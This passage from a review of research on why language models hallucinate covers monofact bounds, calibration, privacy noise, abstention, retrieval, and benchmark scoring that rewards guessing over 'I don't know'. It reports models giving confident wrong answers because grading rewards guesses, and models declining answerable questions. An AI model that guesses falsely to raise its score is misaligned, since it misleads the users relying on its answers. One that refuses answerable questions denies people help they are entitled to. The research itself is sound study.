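Their explanation is that upweighting shifts probability towards facts the model has learned confidently, and away from the uncertain region where monofacts (facts that appear only once) and plausible falsehoods look alike. They chose the repeated examples at random. They expect that repeating monofacts specifically would work better, but have not tested this.

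Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Anthropic's chatbot that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers amplified one of its internal features. They also caution that their results may not extend beyond structured biographies. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data to help models generalise, and too much repetition could make a model worse at learning rules, such as the rules of arithmetic.

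### Trends and inequalities

In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues write that this work "largely corroborates" the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala were also the named reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper. They know the theorem very well, but they also have a stake in seeing it confirmed.

"Corroborates" is fair if it refers to the direction of the trends. Miao and Kearns say they treat the lower bound as an approximation and study what happens when its terms vary. To test the inequality itself, they would have to calculate both sides for each model, including the error terms, and check whether any model hallucinated less than the minimum. A proof does not need this confirmation where its assumptions hold. It is more useful to know how close models come to the minimum, which a rising curve does not show.

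The confusion over calibration in their prose matters less than it might, because the formula in their experiments compares the probability the source assigns to each bin of statements with the probability the model assigns to it, as generative calibration requires.

The models are a bigger limitation, because all four neural networks have fewer than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and were about six years old when the study first appeared. Miao and Kearns report that Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that language models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, and that learning them raises hallucination roughly linearly. This finding concerns facts that are new to a model rather than facts that appear once, but it also suggests that facts with little support in the training data contribute to hallucination.

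### Discoveries as well as errors

A model that only repeats statements from its training data cannot discover anything, a point Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues take up in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. The 2024 theorem assumes that every unseen statement is equally unlikely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discovery. In science, though, some untested ideas are much more promising than others.

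Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide unseen statements into two groups. The frontier contains plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true given the training data. Everything else still obeys the old regularity assumption. If the frontier statements a model generates have an average probability γ of being true, weighted by how often it generates them, then

expected discoveries / expected frontier hallucinations = γ/(1 − γ)

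If every frontier candidate has a 50% chance of being true, the model should produce one hallucination per discovery. If the chances range from 10% to 20%, it should produce between four and nine. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the model has no further information about which candidates are true. A model could produce fewer hallucinations per discovery by choosing candidates that are more likely to be true, but its discoveries would be more incremental.

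They also prove that the monofact rate limits discovery from both sides. Leaving out the small error terms, the expected probability of generating a discovery lies between

α × (1 − ρ) × (MF − Mis) and β × (MF + Mis)

where ρ is the fraction of the model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier. With a monofact rate of 20%, miscalibration of 0.02, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, a model would make discoveries between 0.9% and 6.6% of the time. The proof requires that no group used to measure calibration contains both frontier candidates and statements from the training data. This is a demanding condition, because the groups depend on the model's probabilities, and a model may give a good guess the same probability as a fact it has seen once.

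Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the idea on two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In a materials task, the model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 snapshot. In a genomics task, the model had to find the single edit to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce specified changes in gene-regulating activity in three cell types.

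They trained models at eleven monofact rates from 0% to 100%, keeping the number of examples fixed. Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models, with either one attempt or 16. For gpt-oss-20b on materials, the success rate with 16 attempts was 21.3% at a monofact rate of 0%, 22.5% at 50% and 27.8% at 100%. Most of that gain came above a monofact rate of 50%, although the theoretical limits rise linearly.

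These experiments vary how isolated the training examples are from one another, which is related to the monofact rate in the theorem but not the same. In the materials task, a "monofact" is a chemical system (a set of elements) that appears in only one training example. Water and hydrogen peroxide are different materials but belong to the same system, hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set with a monofact rate of 0% can consist entirely of formulas that appear once. In the genomics task, a monofact is a DNA sequence that shares no stretch of more than 150 letters with any other training sequence.

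The researchers checked whether variety alone could explain the trend. They built sets of 10,000 examples that all covered the same 5,000 chemical systems, and discovery still rose as the monofact rate went from 0% to 40%. But with the number of systems fixed, a higher monofact rate also means larger clusters among the remaining systems, which might also have helped. Every system has two examples at 0%, while at 40%, 4,000 systems have one each and the other 1,000 have six each.

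Hallucination rose with the monofact rate, as expected, only on held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data, where discovery rose too. On the newer materials, 98–99% of the output was absent from the training data at every monofact rate, and a higher rate shifted some of the output from hallucination to discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a change in the mix of elements between the two snapshots, since the theorem covers only the distribution that produced the training data. Their scoring may also overstate hallucination, because an answer has to match the recorded target exactly, and a different formula might meet the same requirements.

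When gpt-oss-20b trained on the second-stage materials data three or five times instead of once, discovery stayed roughly flat as the monofact rate rose. The extra passes increased discovery at low monofact rates and reduced it at high ones, where they also increased calibration error the most. The theory would predict this if miscalibration cancelled out the benefit of more monofacts. However, the theory uses generative calibration, whereas Uzunoglu and colleagues measured confidence calibration, based on how often a model repeated the same formula across 16 attempts.

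### Calibration over meanings

Similar measurements exist for many larger base models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question and used another language model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They treated the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. By this measure, a calibrated model's most common answer is correct on, for example, 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the samples.

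They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with an argument like the one Kalai and colleagues use for pretraining, in which a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. To learn this adjustment, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training small add-ons to make that prediction for five base models. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

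Grouping answers by meaning addresses one obstacle that Kalai and Vempala identified, because it estimates the total probability of a fact across its different wordings. But the method treats each question separately and checks only whether the most common answer is correct. Measuring generative calibration also requires knowing how often each fact appears in the source, and a trivia test does not provide that information. The results make it more plausible that base models spread their guesses when they lack a fact, as the theorem's account of hallucination suggests, but the tests do not measure the miscalibration term.

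Post-training often disrupted this calibration, usually by making models overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version further trained on preferences between answers was much worse. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration, making base models underconfident on mathematics problems. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

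## Does miscalibration, abstention or retrieval get around the bound?

A model can avoid hallucinating by repeating its training facts, each equally often, and generating nothing else. The theorem assumes error-free training data, so everything this model states is true. To calculate its miscalibration, we group factoids that have the same probability under the model, which gives two groups:

- Facts in the training data. The model gives them a total probability of 1, and the source gives them 1 minus the missing mass.
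- All other factoids. The model gives them a total probability of 0, and the source gives them the missing mass.

In each group, the totals differ by the missing mass. Miscalibration is half the sum of these differences, so it equals the missing mass. The monofact rate estimates the same quantity. Subtracting miscalibration from it therefore leaves about zero, and the theorem no longer guarantees any hallucination.

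Other miscalibrated models do much worse. In the toy world of 100 lunch reports, 10 are true and equally common, and the training data contain 8 of them. The table compares four models that each spread their probability evenly within the groups they use.

| Model | Probability on unseen reports | Miscalibration | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats only training facts | 0% | 0.2 | 0% |
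| Matches the missing mass | 20% | 0 | 19.6% |
| Guesses twice as often | 40% | 0.2 | 39.1% |
| Repeats one falsehood | 100% | 1 | 100% |

The first and third models are equally miscalibrated, but one never hallucinates and the other hallucinates 39% of the time. The last model is as miscalibrated as possible and is always wrong. Miscalibration therefore allows a low hallucination rate but doesn't guarantee one. The rate falls only if the model moves probability away from unseen statements, or in Das and Srivastava's terms, if it innovates less.

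The model that repeats its training facts also has infinite pretraining loss, because it assigns zero probability to facts that make up 20% of the source.

### Upweighting and privacy noise

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared two ways of disturbing a model's probabilities. Miao and Kearns's upweighting method repeats selected training examples. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model, which protects personal details but makes rare facts harder to learn.

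They began with a bigram model and made-up statements, each combining one of 40 people, one of 25 foods and one of 25 places. They designated 2,000 of the 25,000 possible statements as true and drew 200 training samples from those. Repeating some of the samples ten times reduced hallucination modestly, but more repetition did not always help. Privacy noise increased hallucination, and more noise increased it further.

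Upweighting adds to the counts of pairs that occur in true statements. Ramesh and colleagues instead added the privacy noise to the count of every possible pair and set negative results to zero, which leaves about half of the pairs that never occurred with a positive count. The model then generates many new combinations, and 92% of all possible statements are false. The experiment illustrates that it matters where a method moves probability, but it does not test the inequality. With only 11.5 false statements for each true one, the sparsity term is far above 1 at 95% confidence, so the 2024 theorem guarantees nothing here.

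Larger models also became less accurate with privacy noise. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles that included new ones about AI. They had it write articles on the AI topics and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The share was 37.7% without privacy, 33.8% with moderate privacy and 31.6% with stricter privacy, although the first drop was not statistically significant. VaultGemma, a Google model with 1 billion parameters and private pretraining, scored 43.2% on the same topics, against 51.9% for the similar but non-private Gemma 3.

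In the fine-tuned models, privacy noise spread probability over more possible next words. This is consistent with the bigram result, but the models had also learned less. In a separate test on GPT-2, the stricter privacy settings kept the model from learning made-up facts that appeared 60 times in each pass through the data.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model that generates text without a prompt can stick to facts in its training data. When people ask it questions, they choose the subject, so it needs another way to avoid guessing.

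Suppose a source always answers 1,000 equally common questions about birthdays, and the training data contain 800 of the answers. A model that imitates the source gives a date every time, and nearly all of its 200 guesses are wrong. Another model gives the 800 dates it learned and answers "I don't know" to the other questions. When asked for its confidence, it reports 100% for each learned date and 1 in 365 for a guess at any other, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it abstains 20% of the time and the source never does, so its calibration gap is 0.2. The missing mass is also 0.2, so the lower bound on its hallucination rate disappears.

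Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for prompts with exactly one valid response, which depends on counting "I don't know" as an error. This bound has no calibration term, so a model can't avoid it by being miscalibrated. A model that has to name a stranger's birthday will be wrong about 364 times out of 365, however it distributes its guesses.

Kalai and colleagues write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". This is true of generative calibration, but it does not mean that an honest model's confidence must be poorly calibrated. Kalai and Vempala present OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4 as a sign that post-training trades calibration for fewer hallucinations, but the plots concern confidence calibration, which the theorem does not require a model to lose. The plots also cover only one model.

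To abstain at the right times, a model also has to recognise what it does not know, which the theorem does not rule out. The calibrated memorising algorithm from the 2024 paper keeps a list of every fact it has seen, so it could flag each of its inventions, but it generates them anyway to match the source. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity, its word probabilities or its answers to follow-up questions.

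### Why models still guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training because the usual way of grading models discourages abstention. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses when it doesn't know, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. If it abstains instead, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Guessing therefore gives higher accuracy, but abstaining scores higher, 60 to 28, if a point is deducted for each error.

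More generally, if an error costs L points and an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

If a correct answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, then answering has a positive expected score only when the probability p of being correct is greater than L/(1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points make it worth answering only above 50%, 75% and 90% confidence. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, and adding such penalties to the main benchmarks.

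They give a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

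Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The net score below is the share of correct answers minus the share of errors.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Net score | Net score with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43% | 52% |
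| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5% | 28% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7% | 14% |

The check improved every net score and reduced every accuracy score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With open rubrics, it improved the results at every penalty. But when the penalty was zero, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the gains of one or two percentage points there are not evidence for abstention.

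Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. Open rubrics expose this overconfidence, but developers would still have to remove it through training.

### Objections to the grading argument

The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy can penalise a useful method, but not that this is why models hallucinate. In their web summary, Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They claim that developers choose data, training methods and models partly by benchmark scores. This is plausible, but they do not measure how much hallucination results from it.

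Benchmark scoring encourages guessing more directly when developers use it for training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where any response without a matching number earns no reward. The paper considers the argument stronger for multiple-choice questions, where even a random choice has a reasonable chance of being right. On open-ended questions, guessing helps only if the model has some useful information. Kalai and colleagues can reply that abstaining is never optimal because some answer always has a positive chance of being correct, but the incentive to guess is tiny if that chance is one in a million.

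*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument and extends it to reward models, which score answers during post-training. Language models used as judges tend to score longer answers higher and may mark fluent falsehoods as correct. Penalizing errors would then not be enough, because the judge would miss some of them.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how confident an answer should be, so tests without a stated penalty are more realistic. Coordination is also a problem, because every major benchmark would have to change its scoring, as Maginative's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* notes. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its instructions an abstention could still score lower than a fair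 answer that contained hallucinations.

Penalties for wrong answers may also be unsuitable for some tasks. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, agrees that grading without penalties encourages guessing about facts, but adds that uncertain attempts can be useful in programming. Kalai and colleagues also want confidence targets in SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, but the case for them is weaker there because running the tests can reveal bad code before anyone relies on it.

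Models can also abstain too often. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain eliminated hallucinations for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a 50-question test, but the models declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Training may manage this trade-off better than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for abstaining during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

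### How often models guess

When Artificial Analysis launched its test of factual knowledge in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one to a difficult question. Models also differed greatly in how often they guessed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to 88% of the questions it did not answer correctly and abstained on the rest, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 48%.

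Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, but it differs from the one in the theorem. It is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

whereas the theorem uses the share of everything the model generates that is false. A model with 95 correct answers and 5 wrong ones has a rate of 100% on the firm's measure, though only 5% of its answers are false. A model with 10 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 80 abstentions has a rate of 11%, though it makes twice as many errors. The questions are also difficult ones that the firm selected, while the theorem concerns prompts or texts drawn from the same source as the training data. A low rate on this test therefore does not mean that a model has beaten a particular monofact rate.

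The hallucination rates that developers report also depend on how they measure them. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% on launch day. The rate for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time, which suggests OpenAI had changed how it calculated the rate.

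### Looking things up

Retrieval lets a model consult a database or the web while it writes an answer. Kalai and Vempala support retrieval even if the database contains only the model's training data, because it can correct errors about facts that the model saw in training but failed to store, such as book titles.

A system that keeps its training documents and searches them cannot retrieve facts that were missing from the training data, so the 2024 theorem still applies to it. It can lower its hallucination rate to roughly the monofact rate while staying calibrated. To go lower, it has to become miscalibrated, for example by answering only when it finds a matching record. It then behaves like the model that repeats its training facts, with the same gap between its output and the source.

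The 2024 proof relies on the model being complete before it is determined which unseen factoids are true. Web search breaks this assumption because it lets a system obtain evidence about those factoids after training. If the missing mass is 20% and a search reliably finds three quarters of the missing facts, the system has to guess or abstain on only the remaining 5%.

Kalai and colleagues nevertheless say that their analysis covers models that use search and retrieval. Their general inequality does cover them, because it holds for any probabilities over answers, however a system produces them. But the lower bound on hallucination may be very low for these systems. If search helps a system tell valid answers from errors, its misclassification rate falls, and so does the bound. A larger calibration gap also lowers the bound, and the argument for expecting a small gap concerns pretraining.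 Their version of the monofact bound assumes that the algorithm receives only the training examples, so it does not cover a system that searches elsewhere.

Once a search has found the right document, the system still has to report its contents correctly. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, because it could check its answer against the text and discard any mistakes. They note that OpenAI reported a larger reduction in these contradictions for GPT-4 than in errors made without a source document.

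Kalai and colleagues cite studies from 2020 to 2025 in which retrieval reduced hallucinations. An overall reduction doesn't measure how much retrieval helps with rare facts, which matter most for the theorem. To measure that, researchers would need to sort questions by how often the answers appear in the training data, and separately by whether the search can find them. A fact that appears on one obscure page may be hard both to learn and to retrieve.

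Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot reach 100%, even with search, because search cannot find some facts, such as unlisted birthdays. They add that when a search fails, ordinary grading still rewards a guess over "I don't know".
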